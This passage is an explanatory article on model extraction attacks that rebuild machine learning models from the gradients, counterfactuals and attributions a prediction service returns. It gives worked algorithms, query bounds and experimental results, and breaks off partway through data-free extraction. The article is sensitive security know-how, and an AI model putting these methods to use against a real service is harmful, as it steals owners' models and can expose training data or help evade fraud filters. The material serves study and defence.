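# Reconstructing machine learning models from their explanation outputs

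## What does a service reveal when it explains a prediction?

Model extraction, also called model stealing or model reconstruction, means building a copy of a machine learning model from its predictions on chosen inputs. The original, called the target model, runs on its owner's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect it. The copy is called the surrogate model. Since 2018, researchers have studied services that return an explanation with each prediction, such as a map of the pixels that influenced it or the smallest change to the input that would reverse it. Some of these explanations let an outsider build the copy with far fewer queries than predictions alone would require.

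A prediction service lets customers query a model through a web interface. In each query, the customer sends one input (a loan application, a photograph, the structure of a molecule) and the service returns an output. The simplest output is a label, the class the model chooses, such as "spam". Many services add a score, which is the probability or other number the model gives for that class. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) looked at five machine learning services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and found that four returned scores as well as labels. At that time, Google let model owners sell access to their models for at least 50 US cents per thousand queries.

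A customer who can copy the model has no reason to keep paying for it, so this kind of business depends on secrecy. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), which presented the first attack through gradients, gives three reasons for keeping models secret. Models have commercial value, people who know how a fraud or spam filter works can often get round it, and a model may leak information about its training data, which can include health or financial records. Owners of drug-screening models also typically offer them only as online services, to protect their intellectual property, according to *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025).

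The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has heard the same concerns. Its guidance *Benefits and risks*, now under review, lists commercial sensitivity, other people's personal data and the risk of people gaming the system as possible limits on what a company tells the people it makes decisions about. The ICO does not think the explanations it recommends will normally expose trade secrets, but whether they do depends a good deal on what they contain.

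### A small loan model

Suppose a lender decides on two numbers, income and debt, each in some fixed unit. The lender's model computes

$$z = 2 \times \text{income} - \text{debt} - 1$$

and the lender approves the loan if $z$ is at least 0. To turn $z$ into a probability of approval, the model applies the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and gives exactly one half at $z = 0$. The secret consists of three numbers: a weight of 2 on income, a weight of −1 on debt and a constant of −1. The line where $z = 0$ is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the decision changes.

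An applicant with income 1 and debt 2 gets $z = 2 - 2 - 1 = -1$. The label is "refuse" and the approval score is about 0.27.

An outsider learns from the label that this applicant falls on the refusing side of the boundary. Infinitely many lines would put the applicant on that side, including some for which more debt helps an applicant. The score provides much more information. An outsider who knows that the model is logistic can invert the function to convert 0.27 (with a few more decimals) to −1, which gives an equation: the income weight, plus twice the debt weight, plus the constant, equals −1. One equation is not enough to find three unknowns, but the scores of two more applicants generally supply the other equations needed. Tramèr and colleagues used this kind of equation-solving to copy models from scores alone.

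### Four kinds of explanation

An input gradient is the list of rates at which a model's output changes as each input feature changes. To show this as a picture, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed how fast a class score changed with each pixel of a photograph in each colour channel, ignored the signs, and kept the largest channel value for each pixel. The result is a saliency map. In a photograph of a boat, the bright pixels would be expected to fall mostly on the boat. Milli and colleagues use the term more broadly, and their simplest saliency map is the raw gradient. The difference matters to an attacker because the raw gradient keeps the signs and separate channel values that the picture leaves out.

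A counterfactual explanation describes a nearby input that would have received a different decision. The standard example comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*: a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. The ideal counterfactual changes the input as little as possible, so it lies at or just over the decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help applicants understand the decision, contest it and do better next time, and they saw it as an advantage that the company need not disclose the model's internal logic. They also wanted companies to explain favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, whereas a lender that explains only its refusals gives counterfactuals only on the approval side of the boundary.

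Feature attributions assign a number to each feature's contribution to one prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it. The paper's method, LIME, makes many altered versions of the input with parts removed, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a short linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

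Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, base SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP treats features as the players and assigns each one its average effect on the prediction when it is added to different sets of the others. Features that have not yet been added need stand-in values, so the results depend on the choice of baseline. Exact SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method depends on such choices. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two services could therefore run the same model and release quite different attributions.

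Some models take a graph as input, meaning a set of nodes with links between them, such as atoms and bonds or people and their friendships. An explanation can mark the part of the graph that mattered to the prediction. GNNExplainer, introduced by Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), picks out a small subgraph and a few features of its nodes. In a molecule, the subgraph might be a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). For a person whom the model expects to like basketball, it might be a cluster of friends who enjoy ball games. Ma and colleagues point out that such explanations often come as graded importance scores, one for every node.

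### What counts as a copy

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the surrogate gives the same answer as the target model, whether or not that answer is correct.

Suppose a lender knows whether each of ten past borrowers repaid. The target model classifies nine of them correctly and gets the fourth wrong. A surrogate also classifies nine correctly but gets the seventh wrong. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but they disagree about the fourth and seventh borrowers, so the surrogate's fidelity is only 80%. A surrogate with no errors would have a fidelity of only 90%, because it would not reproduce the target's one mistake.

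Which measure matters depends on the attacker's goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that performs the task, and may be happy with one that outperforms the original. An attacker on reconnaissance wants to study the copy to plan attacks on the original, such as finding inputs that fool it, so it helps if the copy reproduces the original's mistakes.

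The most demanding goal that Jagielski and colleagues consider realistic is functional equivalence, which means the surrogate gives the same output as the target model on every possible input. Recovering identical parameters is unrealistic because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. In a network built from the common ReLU units (which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero), doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out leaves every answer unchanged. Whether two models are equivalent also depends on whether the service returns labels or scores. Doubling the loan model's three numbers gives $4 \times \text{income} - 2 \times \text{debt} - 2$, which approves and refuses exactly the same people, so the two models are equivalent if the service returns labels. They are not equivalent if it returns scores, because the score for the applicant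 with income 1 and debt 2 falls from 0.27 to 0.12.

High fidelity on a test set does not prove that a copy is functionally equivalent to its target. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on all but a minute fraction of inputs, so the number of queries needed to find an exception can grow exponentially with the network's width. They also prove that checking two networks for equivalence is NP-hard in general, even with access to both sets of weights, which means that no efficient method is known. A claim of exact recovery therefore needs a proof for a particular family of models, with its assumptions stated. Retraining does not guarantee a perfect match either. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had the target's full training data and training settings, and the best copy reached a fidelity of 93.4%.

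### Why "black-box" is too coarse

Security researchers usually classify attacks by whether the attacker can see the model's parameters (white-box) or can only send queries (black-box). Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", the security field's term for a critical survey), argue that this division stops working once services explain their predictions. Researchers have used "black-box" both for services that return only a label and for services that return a full input gradient. Both kinds of service hide the parameters, but for a colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, the gradient is a list of 120,000 numbers, each computed from those parameters.

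Their remedy is to describe what the attacker knows about the model separately from what the interface discloses. A full description also gives the attacker's goal, any outside data the attacker holds, the number of queries available, and how the attacker came by the explanation. They find five ways of obtaining one:

1. The service returns it in answer to the attacker's own query (target-released).
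2. The attacker works it out from the service's predictions, or from a surrogate (attacker-derived). Switching off the explanation feature does not prevent this.
3. An explanation that the service prepared for someone else reaches the attacker through sharing, a leak or interception (secondary disclosure).
4. The attacker has the kind of access that developers or auditors have (privileged access).
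5. The owner publishes a simplified model that approximates the whole target, and the attacker studies that (released global artefact).

To judge how much an explanation gives away, one has to know how the same attacker would have fared without it. Oksuz and colleagues define this difference, the marginal leakage, as

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

where $M$ is a measure of success such as fidelity, $A$ the attack, $o$ the labels or scores, $e$ the explanations, $K$ the attacker's background knowledge and $Q$ the number of queries. Suppose an attack reaches 95% fidelity after 500 queries with explanations and 88% after 500 without. The marginal leakage is then seven percentage points. One can also hold fidelity fixed and count the queries saved, which is often more telling, since a patient attacker may reach the same fidelity either way.

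Many experiments do not measure what the definition describes. A new attack often changes the query strategy or the surrogate architecture as well as adding explanations, and the published improvement combines the effects of all these changes. Oksuz and colleagues give an example from membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. One attack that used explanations did much better than its predecessors, but a version of it without explanations also improved substantially.

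Whether explanations look dangerous can depend on how queries are counted. Ribeiro and colleagues report a running time for LIME when it uses 5,000 altered inputs to produce a single explanation. An attacker who receives that explanation pays for one query and gets a summary of thousands of the model's answers. From the attacker's side, counting this as one query rather than 5,000 seems right, because the service bills for one and a query limit would count one.

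The survey covers 25 studies, found up to 2 August 2026, of attacks that use an explanation. Thirteen concern model extraction, nine concern membership inference, and four concern the reconstruction of private records or attributes, with one study counted in two groups. In all thirteen extraction studies, the service returns the explanation in response to the attacker's query, and one of them also tests explanations that the attacker derives. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) is a broader review, covering 57 articles on privacy risks and protections.

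Thirteen studies is a small number, and they cover the types of explanation unevenly. Six use counterfactuals, four use feature attributions or importance maps, two use gradients and one uses graph explanations. Of the four on attributions and importance maps, three share a first author, Anli Yan, and the fourth is by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday themselves. The target models classify tables, images or graphs, and none works on text.

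## How can a network be recovered from its gradients?

For a linear model, one explanation is enough. Take the small loan model again, with its weights of 2 and −1 and its constant of −1. The refused applicant, with income 1 and debt 2, has a score of $p = 0.269$. Suppose the service also returns the input gradient of that score:

$$\nabla p = (0.393,\ -0.197)$$

The logistic function has slope $p(1-p)$, so this gradient is the list of weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$. The attacker knows $p$, calculates $0.269 \times 0.731 = 0.197$, and divides the gradient by it to get the two weights, $(2, -1)$, apart from rounding. The score corresponds to $z = -1$, and the weighted inputs sum to $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$, so the constant must be $-1$. The attacker has recovered the whole model from one response, whereas it took three with scores alone.

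A gradient replaces more scores as the number of features grows. Milli and colleagues give the example of a logistic classifier with no constant term for 784-pixel images, where an attacker needs either 784 scores or one gradient and its score. Two small changes to the explanation would do little to stop the attacker. If the service differentiates $z$ instead of $p$, the gradient is the list of weights, and the attacker doesn't need to divide. If it drops the signs, the loan attacker learns only that the weights have sizes 2 and 1, which leaves four possible sign patterns, and one more score from almost any other applicant identifies the right one.

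### Jumps in the gradient

A neural network's gradient varies from one input to another, so a single gradient cannot reveal all of it. In a ReLU network, however, the gradient changes only in abrupt jumps, and each jump exposes one hidden unit. Milli and colleagues built their theorem on this fact. Their target model computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\ 0)$$

Here $x$ is an input with $d$ features and $h$ is the number of hidden units. Unit $i$ uses its own list of weights $A_i$ to compute the weighted sum $A_i \cdot x$, then applies ReLU. The network adds the units' outputs, weighted by $w_i$. It has one hidden layer, but Milli and colleagues call it a two-layer network because they count the final sum as a layer.

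A unit is on where $A_i \cdot x$ is positive and off where it is negative. The inputs at which it switches form a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two features and a plane if there are three. Together the $h$ boundaries cut the space of inputs into cells. Within a cell the same units are on throughout, so $f$ is linear there and its gradient is constant:

$$\nabla f(x) = \text{the sum of } w_i A_i \text{ over the units that are on}$$

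Crossing unit $i$'s boundary adds or removes one term of this sum, so the gradients on either side differ by $w_i A_i$ or $-w_i A_i$.

The attacker must find pairs of points with a single boundary between them. Milli and colleagues pick a random straight line, $u + tv$, which crosses every boundary somewhere, and run a binary search along it. The attacker compares the gradients at the left end and the midpoint of a stretch of the line. If they differ, at least one boundary lies in the left half, and the search continues there; otherwise it continues in the right half. When the stretch is very short, the attacker records the difference between the gradients at its two ends and starts a new search just to the right. After $h$ searches, the attacker has one difference for each hidden unit.

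A network with two features and two hidden units shows the procedure at work:

$$f(x) = 2\max(x_1, 0) - 3\max(x_2, 0)$$

Let the line be $(-1,-2) + t(1,1)$. Along it, the first feature is $t - 1$ and the second is $t - 2$.

| Stretch of the line | Units that are on | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ below 1 | neither | (0, 0) |
| $t$ between 1 and 2 | the first | (2, 0) |
| $t$ above 2 | both | (2, −3) |

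Suppose an attacker who sees only the gradients searches from $t = -5$ to $t = 5$. The gradient is $(0, 0)$ at $-5$ and at the midpoint, 0, but $(2, -3)$ at 5, so the first jump lies between 0 and 5. At 2.5 the gradient is $(2, -3)$, which differs from the one at 0, so the attacker narrows the search to between 0 and 2.5. The gradient is $(2, 0)$ at 1.25 and $(0, 0)$ at 0.625, so the jump lies between those two points. Subtracting the gradient before the jump from the one after it gives $(2, 0)$. A second search, from 1.25 to 5, converges to the jump at $t = 2$ and gives $(2, -3) - (2, 0) = (0, -3)$.

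### Settling the signs

A jump alone does not determine which side of the boundary the unit is active on. For example, $\max(2x_1, 0)$ switches on as the line crosses its boundary, taking the slope from 0 to 2, while $\max(-2x_1, 0)$ switches off there, taking the slope from −2 to 0. Both produce the jump (2, 0).

Milli and colleagues put both versions of every unit into one formula, each with an unknown coefficient that must turn out to be 1, −1 or 0:

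$$f(x) = a\max(2x_1,0) + a'\max(-2x_1,0) + b\max(3x_2,0) + b'\max(-3x_2,0)$$

There are $2h$ unknowns, so the attacker needs $2h$ values of $f$. The recipe is to take $h$ points from a single cell, together with their mirror images on the other side of the origin. The points (1, 1) and (2, 1) share a cell, and $f$ is −1 at the first and 1 at the second. At the mirror images (−1, −1) and (−2, −1) it is 0. That gives four equations:

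$$2a + 3b = -1, \qquad 4a + 3b = 1, \qquad 2a' + 3b' = 0, \qquad 4a' + 3b' = 0$$

The first two yield $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, and the other two yield $a' = b' = 0$. The surrogate is therefore $\max(2x_1,0) - \max(3x_2,0)$, which computes the same function as the target but with the 2 and the 3 moved inside the units.

The equations separate because these networks have no bias terms. Every unit's boundary therefore passes through the origin, and a unit that is on at a point x is off at −x.

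### How many queries the attack takes

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm provably finds a functionally equivalent surrogate in $O(h \log(h/\delta))$ queries. If it fails, it reports the failure. The bound does not depend on the number of features.

A search can fail in two ways. A boundary may cross the line outside the stretch the attacker searches, or two boundaries may cross it so close together that the attacker records them as one jump. Milli and colleagues bound both risks for a line chosen at random. A given crossing lies farther out than $l$ with probability at most $2/(\pi l)$. Two given crossings lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other with probability at most $3^{4/3}(\varepsilon/c)^{2/3}$, where $c$ measures how far the two units are from being parallel. There are $h$ crossings and fewer than $h^2$ pairs, so the attacker can keep the chance of failure below $\delta$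 by searching a stretch whose length grows like $h/\delta$, down to a resolution that shrinks like $\delta^{3/2}/h^3$. Repeated halving reaches that resolution in a number of steps proportional to $\log(h/\delta)$, and the attacker does this $h$ times.

For a network with 784 features, 100 well-separated hidden units and 78,500 parameters, these bounds come to about 50 gradients per hidden unit, or 5,000 in all, at a 1% risk of failure.

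A simple count suggests that an attacker could not manage with far fewer queries. The network has $dh + h$ parameters, and each response contains $d + 1$ numbers ($d$ slopes and one value), so recovering the network takes at least about $(dh + h)/(d + 1) = h$ queries. The algorithm exceeds this minimum only by a logarithmic factor.

The same attack works without access to gradients, but it needs more queries. Milli and colleagues compare gradient queries with what learning theorists call membership queries. The term comes from asking whether an input belongs to a set, but here a membership query returns the number $f(x)$. The attack needs this number because a class label usually doesn't change when the input moves slightly. The attacker raises one feature by a tiny amount $s$, divides the change in $f$ by $s$, and repeats this for each feature. If all these points stay within one cell, the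 result is the exact gradient. Each gradient now takes about $d$ queries, so the bound becomes $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$. In the example, the attacker needs about four million values instead of 5,000 gradients.

That comparison somewhat overstates the gradient's advantage. In *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, Daniely and Granot (2021) search for the jumps using only the slope along the line, which takes two values to measure, and compute full gradients only beside the jumps they have found. On the same example, their approach would need roughly 170,000 values. Having gradients instead of values therefore saves a factor of about 30, while the straightforward conversion suggests nearly 800.

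### What the theorem assumes

Some of the assumptions cost nothing. Milli and colleagues take each $A_i$ to have length 1 and no two to be parallel, which one can arrange by rescaling or merging units. Others are real restrictions. The attacker knows $h$, may submit any list of real numbers as an input, and receives $f(x)$ itself along with its exact gradient. In the example with 100 units, the search has to tell apart about $2^{49}$ positions along the line, and ordinary 64-bit numbers carry 53 binary digits. A service that rounds its gradients falls outside the guarantee. (The paper's experiments on image classifiers do without the guarantee and train a surrogate in the usual way.)

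The most restrictive assumption is that the $A_i$ are linearly independent, which means that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights. A network can satisfy this only if it has no more hidden units than features. The assumption ensures that gradients from different cells always differ. Without it, jumps can cancel, as Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, show with a network of one feature and three hidden units:

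$$f(x) = \max(x-a,\,0) + \max(x-a-r,\,0) - 2\max(x-a-\tfrac{r}{2},\,0)$$

This function is zero everywhere except for a small bump between $a$ and $a + r$. An attacker who starts a binary search will probably find a gradient of zero at both ends and at the midpoint, and so can't tell which half contains the bump. Finding a bump of width $r$ takes on the order of $1/r$ queries, and the network's designer can make $r$ as small as they like.

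An attacker also cannot avoid the problem by preparing a good list of queries in advance. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) proves that for any finite list of inputs between 0 and 1, two different ReLU networks with three hidden units each can agree on the whole list. The proof places a bump in a gap between the points. Gradients at those points would not help, because they are also zero outside the bump.

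Later papers relax the independence assumption in two ways. The first, used by Chen, Klivans and Meka, is to recover only an approximation of the network. Their algorithm works on every network with one hidden layer, including those with constants, and brings the average squared error on normally distributed inputs below any chosen level. The number of queries it needs grows polynomially with all the relevant quantities, meaning like a fixed power of them, rather than exponentially. The algorithm cuts a line into equal intervals, takes the differences between neighbouring gradients as candidate units, and fits a weighted sum of them by linear regression. It can miss a narrow bump in the network's output, but this adds little to the average error.

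Daniely and Granot still recover the network exactly, with any number of hidden units, by excluding networks with certain coincidences among their weights. Adding a tiny random amount to every weight almost always removes such coincidences. To handle the sign problem, they choose either version of each unit and correct all the mistakes at the end with a single linear term. This works because $\max(z,0) - \max(-z,0) = z$, so choosing the wrong version changes the surrogate only by a linear function.

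### Deeper networks

Milli and colleagues left open whether their result extends to networks with another hidden layer. They also wondered whether, ignoring computing time, about $kh$ queries would be enough for a network with $k$ layers of $h$ units each.

The jumps also occur in deeper networks, but the boundaries where they occur have more complicated shapes. A unit in the first hidden layer still has a flat boundary. A unit in the second layer receives the outputs of the first, so its boundary bends wherever it meets the boundary of a first-layer unit. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows that when two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the deeper unit, and the amount of bending gives the weight between the two units. The paper proves that the full set of boundaries determines the number of layers, their sizes and the weights, up to reordering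 and rescaling units, for almost all networks in which the boundaries of connected units meet. In practice, its algorithm recovered the first layer of networks up to four layers deep, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

Daniely and Granot's algorithm uses only a network's output values to exactly recover a large class of networks with two hidden layers in polynomial time. It identifies which jumps in the gradient come from the first layer, removes that layer, and treats what remains as a network with one hidden layer. The first hidden layer must be no wider than the input, and the final output must always respond to a change in any first-layer unit. Most networks meet the second condition if their second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

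Depth does not in itself destroy the information that an attacker needs. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has a whole region of parameter settings that the function determines completely, apart from reordering and rescaling. An architecture can also have regions where the function leaves the weights undetermined, even though no unit is superfluous. The result doesn't establish how many queries are needed to recover the parameters, but it does allow the earlier count to be repeated for deep networks. An extra hidden layer adds about $h^2$ parameters, and each response still supplies $d+1$ numbers, so $kh$ queries could be enough only if the hidden layers are not much wider than the input.

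*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers the worst case, in which an attacker wants guaranteed accuracy at every input for every network of a given shape. The number of values needed grows exponentially with the number of features and with depth, however the attacker adapts the queries. With 15 features, seven layers and modest weights, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

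*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that it may be impossible to copy a network efficiently, even if a small average error is allowed. Beyond a certain fixed depth, a ReLU network can imitate a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. An efficient method for copying all such networks from their output values would break the pseudorandom function and contradict two standard assumptions of cryptography. Access to gradients would not help, because an attacker could already compute each gradient from $d+1$ output values.

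Neither result rules out efficient attacks on particular families of deep networks. The furthest-reaching proof so far covers a family that does not use ReLU. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recovers every weight of $L$-layer networks whose units raise their input to a fixed even power of at least 4 and whose weights after the first layer are never negative. The number of values needed grows roughly like $d^{L^2}$, which is polynomial in $d$ for any fixed depth but enormous for a deep network with many features.

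### Extraction from values and labels alone

The worst-case proofs use networks that contain hidden bumps or ciphers, but networks trained on ordinary data need not contain them, and attacks on these ordinary networks have advanced steadily without using explanations. Jagielski and colleagues built the first practical attack that recovers a one-hidden-layer network from its double-precision outputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extended the attack to deeper networks with techniques from codebreaking. They extracted a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters in about three million queries and under an hour of computing. However, they had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which is infeasible for wide layers.

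*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) introduced a faster method for finding the signs and tested it on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million weights. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that this test assumed the sizes of the weights were already known, and that the existing method for finding them failed after the third layer. They fixed that method and ran the first complete polynomial-time attack on networks with eight hidden layers. Their networks had only eight units per layer. For the one trained on small colour photographs, the attack took about 930 million queries and 20 hours on a desktop processor to recover some 25,000 weights. The copy's outputs were within 0.04% of the target's on 74% of the input region they searched. On a network twice as wide, the complete attack failed at the seventh layer.

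All of these attacks use raw output values, the numbers that a classifier computes before it turns them into probabilities. Many services return only a label, but an attacker can still locate the decision boundary by checking where the label changes, and then measure the direction perpendicular to it. That direction is the gradient of the difference between the two classes' raw outputs, without its length. The boundary bends where a hidden unit switches on or off, so the attacker can look for these bends instead of jumps in the gradient.

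*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind that in theory yields a functionally equivalent copy, but finding the signs took exponential time. A few weeks later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduced this to polynomial time. Units that are almost always on can be an exception. They rarely produce a bend, and *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that observing them switch can become exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. The attacker cannot ignore the error caused by leaving such a unit out.

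Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) report in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that the polynomial method's sign step, when tried on trained networks, read the target's internal states, which a real attacker cannot see. They replaced it with a calculation on bends the attacker has already collected, which usually needs no further queries. With 50 bends per unit, the new step found 506 of 510 signs correctly in a network with five hidden layers of 128 units.

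They then ran the whole attack using only labels, on image classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units. Every surrogate agreed with its target on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, but these inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't measure fidelity on real images. The attacker also had to know the architecture and be able to submit any input, and the network had to be fully connected and run at high numerical precision.

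## Do saliency maps help to copy real image classifiers?

An attacker who only wants a working copy does not need exact recovery. The usual method is to send the target images, record its outputs, and train a surrogate to reproduce them. If the service also returns input gradients, the attacker can train the surrogate to match those too. This technique, called gradient matching, works on targets of any depth, whereas the theorem of Milli and colleagues covers only networks with one hidden layer.

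For each image $x$, they minimise a joint loss:

$$\ell_J(x) = \|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat{f}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\ell_M(x)$$

Here $f$ is the target and $\hat{f}$ is the surrogate. The first term sums the squared differences between their gradients over all pixels. The second term, $\ell_M$, is the cross-entropy between their outputs, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of class probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) gives a more general form that replaces the distance between gradients with a distance between any two explanations.

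Suppose both models give an image a score of 0.9 for "boat", but the target relies on one pixel and the surrogate on another. Their gradients for these two pixels are $(0.5,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 0.5)$. An attacker who compares only the scores finds no error to correct. But the gradient term equals $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and reducing it makes the surrogate rely on the same pixel as the target.

### Ten gradients against a thousand ordinary queries

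Milli and colleagues tried this on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and frogs). They trained the targets on 50,000 digits or 40,000 photographs and gave the attacker 10,000 separate, unlabelled images. The surrogate had the same architecture as the target. To see what the gradients added, they also trained surrogates on $\ell_M$ alone, using ordinary queries that return no explanation. Little else differed between the two attackers, so the comparison comes close to measuring marginal leakage.

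On MNIST, the surrogate of a convolutional network (the standard design for images, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture) reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. For the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, the surrogate needed 100 gradient queries, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones. The simplest target, a one-layer network for digits, required one gradient query instead of 1,000 ordinary ones.

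Gradients reduced the number of queries by less for larger networks. VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper convolutional designs, needed only about ten times fewer queries with gradients to reach 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Networks of this type can do far better than 75%, so the tenfold figure describes the early part of the copying. All these results measure accuracy, which is what matters to a thief, but not how many of the target's mistakes the surrogate reproduces, which matters to an attacker on reconnaissance.

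Services often process gradients before displaying them, because raw gradients make speckled pictures. SmoothGrad, a common remedy, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting gradients. Milli and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking maps and found practically no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients, so averaging gave the model almost no protection against copying in their experiment.

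### Wrong architectures and random images

A real attacker may not know the target's architecture, so Milli and colleagues also tested surrogates with a different design from the target. Gradients still helped. Copying the one-layer digit model with a two-layer network took about 100 times fewer queries with gradients than without. In the opposite direction, gradients reduced the number of queries only tenfold at first. Gradients seem to help more when the surrogate is more complex than the target, and an attacker can choose a large surrogate. This rule is harder to apply to big networks. Gradients reduced the number of queries tenfold when VGG11 copied ResNet-18 but very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG11, and Milli and colleagues were unsure which network is more complex.

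They also tested an attacker who has no suitable images and sends random noise instead. The surrogate of the convolutional digit model reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but only 71% after 10,000 ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, 10 gradient queries gave 50%, while 10,000 ordinary queries gave 11%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Gradients helped more with noise than with real images. One likely reason is that a classifier's scores on noise carry little information about how it separates digits or photographs, whereas its gradients still depend directly on its weights.

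### Savings per query and per number

A hundredfold saving seems less remarkable given how much each response contains. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the gradient of one class score contains 784 numbers, while an ordinary response contains only ten, one score for each digit. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels, so each gradient contains 3,072 numbers.

The response may be larger still if the service returns a gradient for every class. The fact that a single query copied the one-layer digit model suggests that it does, because a ten-digit classifier of this kind has 7,840 weights and one gradient would reveal only 784 numbers. To allow for both possibilities, the table's last two columns show how many numbers the gradient attacker receives in total, as a multiple of how many the ordinary attacker receives to reach the same accuracy.

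| Target | Saving in queries | Numbers received, one gradient per response | Numbers received, ten gradients per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 100 times | 0.8 times | 8 times |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 100 times | 3 times | 31 times |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 10 times | 31 times | 307 times |

Measured this way, the saving nearly disappears in the most favourable case and becomes a loss in all the others. A single number from a gradient helps the attacker no more than a score does, and for the larger networks it helps much less. Gradients are useful because the service returns hundreds or thousands of these numbers in one response and charges for one query. The attacker's saving therefore depends on the size of the explanation as well as its kind.

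### A retest with smaller gains

In *On the amplification of security and privacy risks by post-hoc explanations*, Quan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with six kinds of explanation and four datasets. Their attacker knew the target's architecture and had part of its training data. They measured how far the surrogate's accuracy fell below the target's.

On CIFAR-10, an attacker using ordinary queries needed 10,000 of them to make a copy whose accuracy was within 25 percentage points of the target's. Raw gradients cut this by 84%, to about 1,600. A copy 25 points less accurate than the original would not be much use to most attackers. On MNIST, the number of queries fell by a factor of up to about ten.

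On the other two datasets, the explanations hardly helped. On a set of Covid images, the surrogate stayed about 40 points behind the target with or without most types of explanation, and matching raw gradients made it worse. The exception was Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map of the regions that supported a prediction and narrowed the gap from 42 points to 30 with 2,000 queries. On HAR, a time-series dataset, only Grad-CAM helped, and only marginally.

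Quan and colleagues link these failures to small gradients. The mean squared value of a gradient entry was 0.74 on CIFAR-10, 0.0022 on the Covid images and less than a billionth on HAR. They blame overfitting, because a model that fits its training data very closely gives predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1, which barely respond to small changes in the input. Likewise, the factor $p(1-p)$ in the loan model's gradient is 0.25 for an applicant on the boundary but about 0.0001 for one whose approval score is 0.9999. Grad-CAM's values stayed much larger than the gradients on the two difficult datasets, which fits this account.

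Small gradients may still contain useful information. In these experiments the explanation term had a weight of at most 1, and its values on HAR were tiny, so it could hardly influence the training there. An attacker who first scaled up the gradients might do better, as long as the service had not rounded them to zero. The retest shows that plain gradient matching can fail on confident models, but it does not show that such models are safe.

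### Copying without any images

An attacker may have no images resembling the training data, for instance if they are medical scans. Random noise is a poor substitute on anything harder than digits. Data-free extraction uses a generator instead, a second network that turns random numbers into images. The attack repeats two steps:

1. The attacker queries the target with generated images and trains the surrogate to agree with it.
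2. The attacker trains the generator to produce images on which target and surrogate disagree.

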